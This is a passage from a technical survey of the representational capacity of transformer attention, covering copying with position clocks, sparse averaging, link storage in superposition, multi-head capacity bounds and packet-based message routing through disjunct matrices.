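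For a million positions, the first eight primes are enough, because their product, 9,699,690, exceeds a million. They take 16 coordinates and give a gap of about 0.05. This is billions of times larger than the gap for the single circle of addresses considered earlier, so this encoding needs far less precision.

Guo and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently large maximum length N, a two-layer transformer of this kind copies every string of up to N tokens, however repetitive, and stops correctly. The width grows as log N / log log N, and the bits used for each number grow as log log N. The guarantee depends on counters outside the attention computation, which give every position its exact index modulo each prime.

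### Why some models cannot stop

Guo and colleagues prove that widening the 2024 construction would not make it stop correctly. Their proof covers a class of transformers that includes Hard-ALiBi models and models whose only position information comes from the mask on later tokens. It assumes that attention adds its weights one at a time and rounds after every addition, so repeatedly adding the same number eventually has no effect. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, repeatedly adding 1 stops at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256.

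Once a run of identical tokens is long enough, adding one more leaves every later calculation unchanged. After correctly writing the last "a" of a long run, the model repeats the same calculation at the next step and wrongly writes another "a". The run length needed for this depends on the model's depth, its precision and the reach of its windows, but not on its width.

With exact sums, the total weight on the run could still reveal its length. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to other ways of adding up the weights, so the proof does not directly explain errors in commercial models.

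They also trained small models to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of which contained long runs of the same letter. For strings near the maximum length, the table shows the average share that each model copied perfectly, including the stop.

| Position scheme | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
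| ALiBi | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Rotated values | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model with rotated values had two layers and was half as wide as the others, which had six. The comparison is not quite even, because the other models stopped training after their progress stalled, at 81,000 to 145,000 updates, while the rotated-value model trained for about 150,000. Its loss had barely moved for the first 40,000 updates, so some of the others might also have improved with longer training.

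Accuracy on longer strings is stronger evidence that the model uses its clocks. The clocks had periods of 5, 7, 11 and 13, so collisions should begin just beyond length 5,005. Between lengths 2,008 and 5,000, the model's average accuracy was at least 98% on all three kinds of string. At length 5,008, accuracy on random letters was 0.35%. On strings of a single letter, the three training runs scored 73%, 91% and 3%. Confusing two positions in these strings does no harm if both hold the same letter, but confusing a letter with the end marker makes the model stop at the wrong time. The model thus learned to use the position hash during training, although the researchers had built in the clocks.

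### What frontier models do

Large commercial models make similar mistakes. Guo and colleagues asked versions of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but often wrote too many or too few letters when the string contained long runs. Qwen3.5 returned nothing 112 times, always on repetitive strings.

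Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reported this weakness in July, in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*. In June they tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, with extended reasoning off or low for at least the last three. One task was to copy binary strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols that were either highly repetitive or 95% one symbol. Another was to rewrite 200 to 500 measurements from a simulated periodic signal as a Python list. All five models failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs, even though the inputs were far below the models' maximum length. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

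In a further experiment to separate repetition from length, Wen and colleagues repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters until the string had 1,000 letters, then flipped some of the letters at random. The fewer letters they flipped, the worse the three tested models copied the string. This is what one would expect if the models matched recent context, but it would be surprising if they kept track of their position, because a string with fewer flips has a simpler pattern.

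Wen and colleagues conjecture that the models mix both methods. Their direct evidence comes from a tiny RoPE model they trained on strings of up to 100 symbols. It attended partly to the markers around the source, which would help it measure position, and partly to tokens at a fixed distance, which would help it match context. Its last layer often attended to wrong positions near the right one. Nobody has shown that the commercial models work the same way inside.

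Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with RoPE cannot copy every binary string of up to five symbols, because the distance back to the right token depends on the length of the source. A two-layer RoPE transformer of fixed width, however, can copy all binary strings up to a length that grows with the permitted size of its weights. Commercial models have many more layers, so their copying failures probably come from what they learned in training rather than from the architecture. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, still made errors after Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on copying binary strings.

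Their remedy is to give each token a row number and a column number, starting a new row at every line break. If the source and the copy are on separate lines, the token to copy is always one row up at a fixed column offset. They trained two language models with 1.4 billion parameters, one with this scheme and one with RoPE, then fine-tuned both on binary strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. On strings of 4,000 tokens, the two-dimensional model copied 92% correctly and the RoPE model copied none correctly. In these strings, one symbol is usually more common than the other. For highly repetitive strings of 8,000 tokens, the paper's main results give 87.3%, but its appendix gives 1.8% for the same model.

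The scheme also needs the line break. When Wen and colleagues replaced it with an asterisk, a smaller model lost most of its advantage on long strings, while a variant that learns its own rows and columns kept its advantage.

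## Reading from a chosen set of positions, and how many links a head can hold

Each lookup described so far fetches one item. A position that needs three items could use three heads, but one head can also collect all three by giving each a third of its weight. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, call this task sparse averaging and work out how wide a head's queries and keys must be to perform it.

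Each of N positions holds a data vector and a list of q positions. The output at each position is the average of the data vectors at the positions on its list. If position 5 has the list {2, 3, 9}, its output is (z₂ + z₃ + z₉)/3, where zⱼ is the data vector at position j. The lists are part of the input, so one head must handle every possible list. The value at each position is just its data vector. The hard part is finding, for each list, a query that gives equal scores to the q listed positions and clearly lower scores to all the others.

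### Encoding a list in one vector

Using the sum of the listed positions' addresses as the query works perfectly with one-hot addresses, but those take N coordinates. It fails with binary addresses. For example, the sum of (−1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1) is (0, 0, 2), which scores 2 with every address that ends in 1, whether or not it is on the list.

Near-orthogonal addresses work if their inner products are small enough. If different addresses have inner products of at most ε in absolute value, the listed positions score at least 1 − (q − 1)ε and the others at most qε. Keeping the two groups ½ apart requires ε = 1/(4q − 2). For a million positions and q = 3, the random addresses from the *Cookbook* need 17,411 coordinates. For q = 30 they need about 2.4 million, more than the one million that one-hot addresses need. The width grows as q² because ε shrinks as 1/q and halving ε quadruples the width.

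Sanford and colleagues reduce the growth to q log N by keeping the random addresses as keys but choosing the query more carefully. Suppose a list has two positions whose keys have an inner product of ¼. Using the sum of the keys as the query gives a score of 1.25 with each, and dividing the query by 1.25 brings both scores to exactly 1. For a longer list, requiring a score of exactly 1 with every listed position gives q linear equations in m unknowns, where m is the width of the keys. Since m is larger than q, they have many solutions, and the designer can look for one that also scores low at every other position.

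A good solution exists for every list if the keys meet a condition from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse data from few measurements. Let U be the matrix with the keys as its columns, and let v be a vector of coefficients with at most q nonzero entries. The condition requires

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Uv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²,

so any combination of up to q keys has nearly the length it would have if the keys were orthogonal. It also requires |Uv · Uv′| ≤ δ‖v‖‖v′‖ for every v′ that has at most 2q nonzero entries, none of them in the same places as those of v. This is stronger than making each pair of keys nearly orthogonal, because it limits the interference that builds up across a whole group.

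With δ = ¼, every list has a query that scores exactly 1 with the listed positions and between −½ and ½ with the others. Random keys can meet the condition once m reaches Cq log N/δ². The proof gives no value for the constant C, so it shows how the width grows but not how many coordinates a particular head needs.

The score gap stays at ½ as the text gets longer, so for a fixed list length and accuracy, the bits per entry need to grow only as log log N. By contrast, the layer-norm hash needs about 4 log₂N bits to keep its scores distinct.

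### The fewest dimensions that work

With unlimited precision, the factor of log N disappears and 2q coordinates are enough for the keys. Sanford and colleagues give position t the key (t, t², …, t^(2q)). To see why this works for q = 2, suppose the list contains positions a and b, and consider the score

−(t − a)²(t − b)².

It is zero at a and b and at most −1 at every other whole number. Multiplying it out gives a combination of t, t², t³ and t⁴, plus a constant that softmax ignores, so the query only has to hold the four coefficients. For q = 1, the same method gives the quadratic score used for index lookup.

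The keys are the corners of a solid, and a query selects the corners furthest in its direction. A head can read a list of positions evenly if their keys are exactly the corners of one flat face. The points above form a solid in which every set of q corners makes up such a face, however many corners the solid has.

The drawback, as with the quadratic score, is that the numbers get large. With 1,000 positions and q = 3, t⁶ reaches 10¹⁸, where even 64-bit arithmetic cannot resolve a gap of 1.

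No design can do much better than a width proportional to q at fixed precision. Sanford and colleagues prove this by turning a sparse-averaging head into a way for two people, Alice and Bob, to communicate. Each holds q bits, and they want to know whether both have a 1 in the same place. Communication theory shows that they must exchange at least q bits in the worst case.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold q bits and share a model that performs sparse averaging, and assign two positions to each bit. Alice lists the second position of each pair if her bit is 1 and the first if it is 0. Bob stores +1 at the second position if his bit is 1, and −1 everywhere else. The average over Alice's list is −1 if they have no 1 in the same place and at least −1 + 2/q if they do. Alice can let Bob compute this average by sending him her query, which takes mp bits if it has m entries of p bits each. Deciding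 whether they share a 1 requires communication at least proportional to q, so mp must be at least proportional to q. This bound applies to a single head whose output is within 1/(2q) of the true average, and the construction with random keys matches it up to logarithmic factors.

Other architectures need far more memory or width for the same task. A recurrent model that reads the data before the lists needs at least (N − 1)/2 bits of memory, even when each list contains a single position. A fully connected network needs a first layer whose width grows in proportion to N.

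There is also some evidence that training can find such solutions. When Sanford and colleagues trained one attention unit on 20 positions with q = 3, its attention weights came to resemble those of the construction. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) proves that transformers can learn a closely related task.

A head can read many positions, but it compares them only in pairs because each score depends on one query and one key. Suppose every position holds a whole number, and the task is to determine for each number whether adding one other number from the sequence gives a multiple of M. A single head with queries and keys of width 3 can do this. If the task requires adding two other numbers instead, the product of a single attention layer's width, precision and number of heads must grow almost in proportion to N, the number of positions.

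Sparse averaging helps when the other two numbers are at most K places away. Each position j writes its number into coordinate j mod (2K + 1) of its data vector and leaves the other coordinates at zero. Any 2K + 1 consecutive positions all use different coordinates, so the average keeps their numbers separate and a feed-forward network can check every triple. The width needed grows as K log N.

### Letting the sender choose

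In sparse averaging, each receiver specifies which positions it reads from. For message passing, it is more natural for each sender to specify its receivers. Sanford and colleagues (2024) define sparse propagation, in which every position j holds a data vector zⱼ and a set Sⱼ of up to q receivers. Each position receives the average of the data vectors from all positions whose sets include it, or zero if there are none.

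The construction swaps the roles of queries and keys. Receiver i's query is its fixed random vector, and sender j's key is the vector that encodes the set Sⱼ. A receiver in the set scores 1 with that key, and any other receiver scores at most ½. One key can therefore address up to q receivers using a number of dimensions proportional to q log N.

A receiver's attention weights must sum to one even if no sender chose it, so without a default it would return data meant for other receivers. The construction therefore adds a start token, an extra position whose value is zero and whose score with every query is ¾. If at least one sender chose the receiver, those senders outscore the start token by ¼. If none did, the start token outscores all the senders by at least ¼, and the output is zero.

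For softmax, we multiply all scores by c, so that chosen senders score c and the others score at most c/2. With N = 1,000 and c = 28, each of the others gets at most e⁻¹⁴, or about 0.00000083, times the weight of a chosen sender. Together, they get at most about 0.00083 times that weight.

This agrees with the 2023 proof, which sets the factor to 2 ln(4N/ε) rounded up, where ε is the permitted error for data vectors of length at most 1. For ε = 0.004, the factor is 28. Ignoring rounding, the true error is at most about 0.0017, and it is smaller when a list has several members.

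The start token requires a larger factor. At c = 28 it scores 21, so it gets only 0.0009 times the weight of a chosen sender, which does little harm. But for an unchosen receiver, the start token is only 7 points ahead of the senders. A thousand senders at the maximum score of 14 would together get 0.91 times its weight, or 48% of the total. Reducing their combined weight to a thousandth of the start token's requires a factor of about 55, or about 83 for a million positions.

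These are worst cases, since most random vectors would score well below the limit. Sanford and colleagues scale the scores up enough that rounding removes all the unwanted weight.

The definition also allows at most q senders per receiver. The scores would separate correctly without this limit, but a receiver that uses the individual messages must decode them from the average, which gets harder as more messages arrive.

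### Storing many links in one head

In these constructions, the input specifies the links, and an arbitrary function at each position turns a list of positions into a query or key. For lists of three among 1,000 positions, that function amounts to a table with 166 million rows. A language model also needs links that hold in every text, such as the link from each country to its capital. Its query and key matrices can store these links directly, but the size of the matrices limits how many they can hold.

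Suppose the residual stream has d_resid dimensions and represents each feature (here, the mention of a particular country or city) as a direction in that space. If a is the vector at the sending position and b is the vector at the receiving position, the attention score is aᵀWb, where W combines the key and query matrices. To link a city with direction f to a country with direction g, a designer can set W = fgᵀ. The score is then (a · f)(g · b), which is 1 if both features are present and 0 if either is missing, provided the directions are orthogonal.

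Adding several such matrices stores several links. But W can have a rank of at most d_head, the width of the head's queries and keys, and each unrelated link usually adds 1 to the rank. This would limit a head to about d_head links.

Superposition lets a head hold more links. The designer adds up the matrices for all n links, then multiplies the sum by a matrix R that projects onto d_head random directions and scales the result up by d_resid/d_head. The scaling compensates for what the projection removes, so g · Rg is still about 1 and a genuine link scores about 1.

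The other stored links now add noise. If the directions are random and neither feature of a link is present, a · f is typically about 1/√d_resid and Rg · b about 1/√d_head. The link therefore adds an error of about 1/√(d_resid d_head), with a random sign. Errors with random signs partly cancel, so n of them add up to about

√(n / (d_resid d_head)).

This stays below 1 as long as n is less than d_resid d_head. To keep the noise well below the signal for every pair of positions, the number of links must be smaller by a logarithmic factor.

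With 768 dimensions in the residual stream and 64 in the head, the product is 49,152, but keeping the typical noise to 0.1 limits the head to 491 links. That is still nearly eight times as many as the head could store without superposition.

A feature that takes part in many links adds further error. If a city is present but the receiving position mentions none of the countries linked to it, each of those links adds an error of about 1/√d_head, or 0.125 here. With 16 links, the typical total error is 0.5. The number of links that include any one feature should therefore be a small fraction of d_head.

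These limits apply to arbitrary lists of links, but a head can store many more links if they all follow one rule. To link every feature to itself, the designer can use R alone as W. A feature then scores about 1 with itself and about 1/√d_head with any other, and the number of features can grow exponentially with the head's width. The same method works if a single rotation turns each feature into its partner.

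### A limit on the total width

The noise estimate applies to one design and assumes independent errors. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, proves how large the total key width D_K must be in any design. D_K is the number of heads times the key width of each. He represents the links as a directed graph with m items and m′ links, and gives each item a fixed vector with d_model entries, where d_model is the width of the residual stream. Given any selection of the items, an attention layer must find all the links between them.

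Most of the analysis uses a simplified layer without softmax or values, which outputs a link if the score exceeds a fixed threshold in at least one head. A layer that finds the right links among all m items also works for any smaller selection, because removing items does not change the scores of the rest.

Adler obtains a lower bound by counting. The query and key matrices contain 2 × d_model × D_K numbers in total, and different graphs require different settings. If each number carries a fixed number of useful bits, D_K must be at least proportional to

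(m′/d_model) log(m²/m′).

For example, suppose each of 512 items links to one other item, and no two link to the same one. Specifying such a graph takes about 3,900 bits. With vectors of 64 entries, each unit of key width adds 128 numbers to the matrices, so D_K must be at least 30 divided by the useful bits per number. Adler also proves the general bound for real numbers of unlimited precision, if the layer separates links from non-links by a fixed margin and its weights and vectors have bounded size.

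For graphs like this one, he constructs a layer that needs a total key width D_K of only about (m log m)/d_model, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Both bounds therefore imply that the number of links, m, is proportional to D_K × d_model up to logarithmic factors, as in the noise estimate above.

### Why several small heads might beat one large one

Adler argues that having several heads is useful in these graphs because it reduces interference. A common explanation for having several heads is that they let a position attend to several places at once, but that would not help here because every item has only one target.

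His construction gives every item a random signature of +1s and −1s. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of its target. If m = d_model and the items have one-hot vectors, a single head whose width d_k grows as log m is enough. The correct target scores d_k, and the others score around √d_k.

When the items outnumber the dimensions, their vectors overlap. Multiplying a vector by the head's matrix then gives the right signature plus small amounts of every other signature the head stores. This happens to both queries and keys, so in a head that stores B links, about B² unwanted pairs of signatures contribute to each score. The resulting noise is about (B/d_model)√(d_k log m), compared with a signal of d_k. Adler therefore splits the links among m/d_model heads, so each stores only d_model links.

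With 512 items and 64 dimensions, this gives eight heads with 64 links each. A single head storing all 512 links would have eight times as much noise at the same width. The signal grows as d_k and the noise only as √d_k, so to compensate, the single head would have to be 64 times as wide as each small head, or eight times as wide as all of them together.

This comparison holds only for heads that use signatures in this way, as Adler acknowledges. The random-projection head described earlier does not use them, and its noise comes from m unwanted terms rather than m². By the same kind of estimate, a single such head would need a width of only about m/d_model, up to logarithms, which is roughly the total width of Adler's small heads. The calculation explains why splitting helps the signature design, but it does not prove that a wide head must be worse.

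A firmer reason for splitting is that W has only d_model rows and columns. Adding more heads makes new scores possible, but widening a single head beyond d_model does not.

Softmax makes the requirements stricter. Standard attention divides scores by √d_k, so the score gap grows only as √d_k. Suppressing all the wrong items then requires each head's width to grow as (log m)² instead of log m. Heads that do not store an item's link also spread their weight roughly at random over the context. Summing the weights from h heads in a context of ℓ items gives every item a background weight of about (h − 1)/ℓ. With eight heads and 16 items, this is 7/16, just below the threshold of ½ that the construction uses to detect a link. The theorem therefore requires contexts that are long compared with the number of heads.

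### How many links trained layers learn

Adler tested the predictions by training the simplified layer on graphs with 64 to 512 items and one target per item. The items had fixed random vectors with 16, 32 or 64 entries, and each context contained 16 items. He varied the number of heads and the total width, then recorded the smallest total width at which the layer found links with an average F1 score of at least 0.99. The F1 score penalises both missed and false links.

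Accuracy rose sharply within a narrow range of widths. The minimum width was close to 1.19 × (m log m)/d_model, which accounted for 94% of the variation. Excluding three cases where the vectors were very short for the number of items changed the factor to 0.97 and raised the fit to 99%. The best number of heads grew roughly in proportion to m/d_model, and each head had between 5 and 24 dimensions.

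Single heads often failed at every width tested, including with 256 items and 32 dimensions. This shows an advantage for several heads, but widening one head beyond 32 dimensions could not have helped in that case. The advantage also appeared in versions with softmax. In a version where the layer had to retrieve a message from the target, a single head failed with 64 items at 16 dimensions but was competitive at 32.

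The most realistic experiment used a full transformer layer and the fixed token vectors of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each vector has 768 entries, and Adler used 6,144 common tokens. Each input had 16 positions, each holding the sum of two token vectors, followed by a query token. The layer had to look up the query's partner in a fixed list learned in training, find the position containing that partner, and output the other token there. It therefore needed information from only one of the 16 positions.

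Layers with several heads outperformed those with one at every total width from 64 to 512. At 512, the best layers usually had four or eight heads, and their accuracy was close to perfect. Splitting the width among too many heads could reduce accuracy, as it did when eight heads had only eight dimensions each. Single-head layers with a total width of 256 or more either failed completely or reached about 81% accuracy, depending on the random seed, while no layer with two or more heads failed completely.

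These failures may not be due only to a lack of capacity. The random-projection estimate is that a single head of width 512 could store 6,144 links between random 768-dimensional vectors with a typical noise of 0.125, compared with a signal of 1. GPT-2's token vectors are not random, so the actual noise could be higher. But the large differences between training runs suggest that single heads are also harder to train.

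## Sending several messages through one head as redundant addressed packets

Sparse propagation gets each sender's vector to the right receivers, but a receiver with several senders must still recover the individual messages from the average of their vectors. Sanford and colleagues (2024) solve this with a method they call multiple hashing. Each sender writes several copies of every message into its vector, each labelled with the sender's and receiver's addresses, so that at least one copy arrives unmixed.

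Their Lemma 3.2 states that one layer with a single head can deliver all the messages in a text of N positions at once if no position sends or receives more than s of them. The width grows in proportion to s⁴β log N, where β is the number of whole numbers in a message.

### The routing problem

Each position i starts with a set of up to s pairs (message, destination). After the layer has run, position i must hold the set

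Rcvdᵢ = {(message, source) : the source sent this message to i},

which also has at most s members. Both the messages and their destinations can change with every input, so one fixed head has to handle every pattern within these limits.

A head has only one value vector per position, so a sender with messages for two receivers must put both in the same vector, and both receivers get the whole vector. A receiver can therefore get s vectors from s senders, with s messages in each vector. These s² messages arrive averaged together, although at most s of them are meant for that receiver.

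### Packets and slots

The construction divides the value vector into m′ slots of β + 3 coordinates each. A slot can hold one packet:

(message, source, destination, 1).

The final 1 is the validity mark. An empty slot is all zeros, including the mark, so a receiver can distinguish it from a packet whose message is 0.

A fixed binary matrix A determines where the copies go. It has N² rows, one for each pair of source and destination, and one column for each slot. A message from position 1 to position 2 goes into every slot where row (1, 2) has a 1. The row depends only on the two addresses, so it is a hash of them that gives several slots instead of one. Because each pair has only one row, a sender with two messages for the same receiver must combine them into one longer message.

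Giving each message several slots takes far fewer slots in total than giving it only one. With one slot per message, two pairs that shared a slot could collide in some text, so ruling out collisions for every pattern would require a separate slot for each pair, or a million slots for a text of only 1,000 positions.

When A gives the same slot to two messages from one sender, the sender leaves that slot blank. That is, source i writes its packet for destination k in slot j only if A₍ᵢ,ₖ₎,ⱼ = 1 and A₍ᵢ,ₖ′₎,ⱼ = 0 for every other destination k′ to which i is sending. This prevents collisions between a sender's own messages, but messages from different senders can still collide because no sender has information about what the others write.

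### An example with six slots

Suppose there are three messages, each a single number, and six slots.

| Message | From | To | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 1, 3, 5 |

Both of position 1's messages have slot 2, so position 1 leaves that slot blank. Position 2 receives the average of the vectors from positions 1 and 3. The packets below list the message, source, destination and mark.

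| Slot | Position 1 writes | Position 3 writes | Position 2 receives | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 1, 2, 1) | (9, 3, 2, 1) | (8, 2, 2, 1) | corrupted |
| 2 | blank | blank | (0, 0, 0, 0) | blank |
| 3 | blank | (9, 3, 2, 1) | (4.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5) | clean |
| 4 | (7, 1, 2, 1) | blank | (3.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | clean |
| 5 | (4, 1, 5, 1) | (9, 3, 2, 1) | (6.5, 2, 3.5, 1) | corrupted |
| 6 | (4, 1, 5, 1) | blank | (2, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5) | clean |

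Slot 1 looks like a valid packet containing the message 8, from position 2 to itself. Only its mark shows that it isn't. A slot filled by only one of the two senders has a mark of ½, so slot 1's mark of 1 means that both wrote there. The same test rules out slot 5.

Doubling the three clean slots restores the original packets. Slot 3 gives 9 from position 3, and slot 4 gives 7 from position 1. Slot 6 gives 4 from position 1, but that packet is addressed to position 5, so position 2 discards it.

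Position 5 has only one sender, so it receives position 1's vector unchanged. It reads its message, 4, from slots 5 and 6 and discards the 7 in slots 1 and 4.

### The decoder

The same steps work at every position:

1. If all the marks are zero, report that no messages arrived.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest nonzero mark. The number of senders, r, is 1 divided by this mark.
3. Multiply every slot that has this mark by r to recover a packet, and ignore all other slots.
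4. Discard any packet whose destination is not the current position.
5. Remove duplicates and output the message and source from each remaining packet.

The number of senders can be inferred from the marks only because senders leave some slots blank. Attention weights sum to 1, so a coordinate that every sender set to 1 would average to 1 whether there was one sender or ten. A slot that k of the r senders filled has a mark of k/r, so the smallest possible nonzero mark is 1/r.

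Dividing by r can produce fractions that a computer cannot store exactly. With three senders, the message 7 arrives as about 2.333, and multiplying by 3 gives 6.999, which the decoder rounds to 7. Rounding recovers any whole number if the error in the average is below 1/(2r), so the averaging needs only about log₂ r extra bits of precision.

### Why every message has a clean slot

The decoder can go badly wrong if there are no clean slots. Suppose position 3 also sends the number 5 to position 4, using slots 3, 4 and 6. It now leaves slot 3 blank, because both of its messages have that slot. Position 2 then receives these values:

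| Slot | Position 2 receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 2, 2, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (6, 2, 3, 1) |
| 5 | (6.5, 2, 3.5, 1) |
| 6 | (4.5, 2, 4.5, 1) |

The smallest nonzero mark is now 1, so the decoder proceeds as if there were only one sender. It accepts slot 1 and outputs message 8 from position 2, a message that was never sent, and it loses both real messages.

To prevent this, A must be a disjunct matrix, meaning that in any set of at most b rows, each row has a column where it holds a 1 and the others all hold 0. In the example, any three of the four rows meet this condition, but all four together do not. Routing requires b = s², because that is the largest number of messages that can reach one receiver.

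The decoder works for any receiver with r senders, where r is at most s. The senders' vectors contain at most s² messages in total, including those meant for other positions. Because A is disjunct, each of these messages has a slot that none of the others has. The message's sender therefore writes the packet in that slot, and the other r − 1 senders leave it blank. The receiver gets the packet divided by r, with a mark of 1/r.

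Every message therefore has a clean slot, so at least one mark equals 1/r. All nonzero marks are multiples of 1/r, so the smallest of them gives the correct value of r. A mark of 1/r means that exactly one sender wrote in the slot. Senders write only whole packets, so after multiplication the slot contains an intact packet. The decoder thus finds every message and never accepts a mixture.

The argument holds without the blanking rule. If a sender wrote only one of two competing packets, the slot would still contain a whole packet. If the sender instead added the two packets together, including their marks, the slot's mark would be at least 2/r and the decoder would skip the slot.

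### A random matrix with the required property

Sanford and colleagues prove in Fact B.2 that a disjunct matrix with n rows needs at most about 12b² ln n columns. They fill a matrix at random and show that the probability of failure is below 1, so at least one suitable matrix exists.

Let A have d columns, and let each entry be 1 with probability 1/(b + 1), independently of the others. Take a set of b rows and choose one of them. (Smaller sets need no separate proof, because they inherit the property from any larger set that contains them.) In a given column, the chosen row holds the only 1 with probability

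(1/(b + 1)) × (1 − 1/(b + 1))ᵇ⁻¹ > 1/(e(b + 1)).

The inequality holds because (1 − 1/(b + 1))ᵇ is always greater than 1/e. The probability that none of the d columns works for the chosen row is therefore at most

(1 − 1/(e(b + 1)))ᵈ ≤ exp(−d/(e(b + 1))).

There are at most nᵇ sets of b rows, and each set offers b choices of row, so there are at most nᵇ⁺¹ combinations to check. Adding up their failure probabilities, and replacing e with 3 for convenience, shows that the total is less than

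exp((b + 1) ln n − d/(3(b + 1))).

This is at most 1 if d is at least 3(b + 1)² ln n. Since b + 1 is never more than 2b, 12b² ln n columns are enough.

The density of 1s is a compromise, because a higher density gives each message more copies but also causes more collisions. With b = 4, one entry in five is a 1.

### How many slots routing needs

Routing has n = N² rows and b = s², so the formula becomes

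12s⁴ ln(N²) = 24s⁴ ln N.

| Messages per position, s | Slots for N = 1,000 | Slots for N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,653 | 5,306 |
| 3 | 13,429 | 26,858 |
| 4 | 42,442 | 84,883 |
| 10 | 1,657,862 | 3,315,723 |

A text a thousand times longer needs only twice as many slots, but doubling the number of messages multiplies the slots needed by 16.

These numbers are far larger than most texts need. With s = 2 and N = 1,000, a random matrix gives each message about 531 copies. Even when three other messages reach the same receiver, about 272 of these copies arrive clean on average, and the decoder needs only one. The numbers are this large because the proof covers every possible set of four rows, about 4 × 10²² in all.

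The table below shows how the number of slots falls as we tighten the proof or weaken the guarantee. It uses s = 2 and a random matrix with one entry in five set to 1.

| Guarantee | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every set of four rows, by the formula | 2,653 | 5,306 |
| Every set of four rows, without rounding the probabilities | 495 | 1,007 |
| Every set of messages that can meet at a receiver | 320 | 640 |
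| One given pattern of messages, with 99% probability | 113 | 177 |

The figure of 320 is lower than 495 because most sets of four rows never matter. Messages that meet at a receiver must come from two senders that each have a message for that receiver.

The last line drops the guarantee that the matrix works for every text. It assumes that whoever chooses the messages does not know the matrix, in which case all the messages in the text arrive correctly with probability at least 99%. Someone who knew the matrix might find a pattern that makes it fail.

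Because the formula gives more columns than necessary, a designer can use the first random matrix generated without checking it. For N = 1,000, a matrix with 2,653 columns filled at random has less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of being unsuitable.

### Messages of different lengths

The lemma assumes that every message has the same length, so shorter messages need padding. This padding is wasteful if the limit is on the total amount of data instead of the number of messages. Suppose each position may send and receive 16 numbers in total, as one long message, 16 short ones or anything in between. A single head would need slots for 16 messages, each with room for 16 numbers.

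Sanford and colleagues avoid this by sending messages of different lengths through different heads. Long messages need large slots, but far fewer of them, because a position can send only a few long messages. The table gives the width of each head in multiples of 24 ln N.

| Message length | Most messages per position | Relative width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 262,144 |
| 2 to 15 | 8 | 73,728 |
| 16 | 1 | 19 |
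| All lengths in one head | 16 | 1,245,184 |

The three separate heads have a combined width of 335,891, a little over a quarter of the single head's width. In general, the longest message a head handles grows roughly as the cube of the shortest, so the number of heads grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the maximum message length. If s is the limit on the total data, the combined width grows as s⁴ instead of s⁵, apart from the factor of log N.

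### Using one head per message

A head that carries only one message from each sender needs fewer slots. *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reuses the packet encoding with such heads. The paper's attention mechanism reduces computation by finding keys close to each query instead of weighing every pair of positions. Its routing construction uses a special case in which a receiver averages the values whose keys exactly equal its query. Each key can then address only one receiver, so a position with s messages needs s heads.

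Several senders can still choose the same receiver in the same head, so Liu and colleagues apply the general lemma, with its factor of s⁴, which is more than their setting requires. Each sender contributes only one message to a head, and a receiver gets only messages meant for it through that head, so at most s messages can meet and b = s is enough. The matrix also needs only one row per source, because all the messages that meet have the same destination.

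By Fact B.2, each head then needs only 12s² ln N slots, or 12s³ ln N across all s heads. For s = 2 and a million positions, that is 664 slots per head and 1,328 in total. The single-head lemma shows that one head is sufficient, but its construction uses 5,306 slots, about four times as many. With several heads, the packets can also omit the destination. Ordinary softmax attention allows the same reduction, since sparse propagation can restrict each sender to one receiver per head.

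### When the construction is useful

The obvious alternative gives each sender its own block of coordinates. With two messages of one number each, a block needs two coordinates for the messages, two for their destinations and one for a mark, or five in total. For 1,000 positions, separate blocks take 5,000 coordinates, while the packets take 4 × 2,653 = 10,612. For a million positions, separate blocks take five million and the packets 21,224. At the sizes in the formula, the packet scheme therefore uses fewer coordinates only in long texts.

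As a theorem, the result is interesting only if the vectors have far fewer coordinates than the text has positions. The width grows as s⁴, so s has to stay below about N^(1/4). For a million positions, N^(1/4) is about 32, but the constants in the formula set a stricter limit. If each message is a single number, s = 5 needs about 829,000 coordinates, and s = 6 needs more than a million.

Sanford and colleagues left open whether larger values of s were possible. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that they are, if the transformer uses more layers. Each position exchanges packets with at most k others in each layer, and messages reach their destinations through intermediate positions. The width grows as k⁴s log N, where s is the total amount of data a position may send or receive. For example, if s = N^0.5 and k = N^0.05, the width grows as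 N^0.7 log N, which is slower than the length of the text. The number of extra layers does not depend on N, but it rises as the exponent of k decreases.

### What the per-position functions hide

The lemma allows arbitrary functions at each position, so its bound on the width leaves out the work of encoding and decoding the packets.

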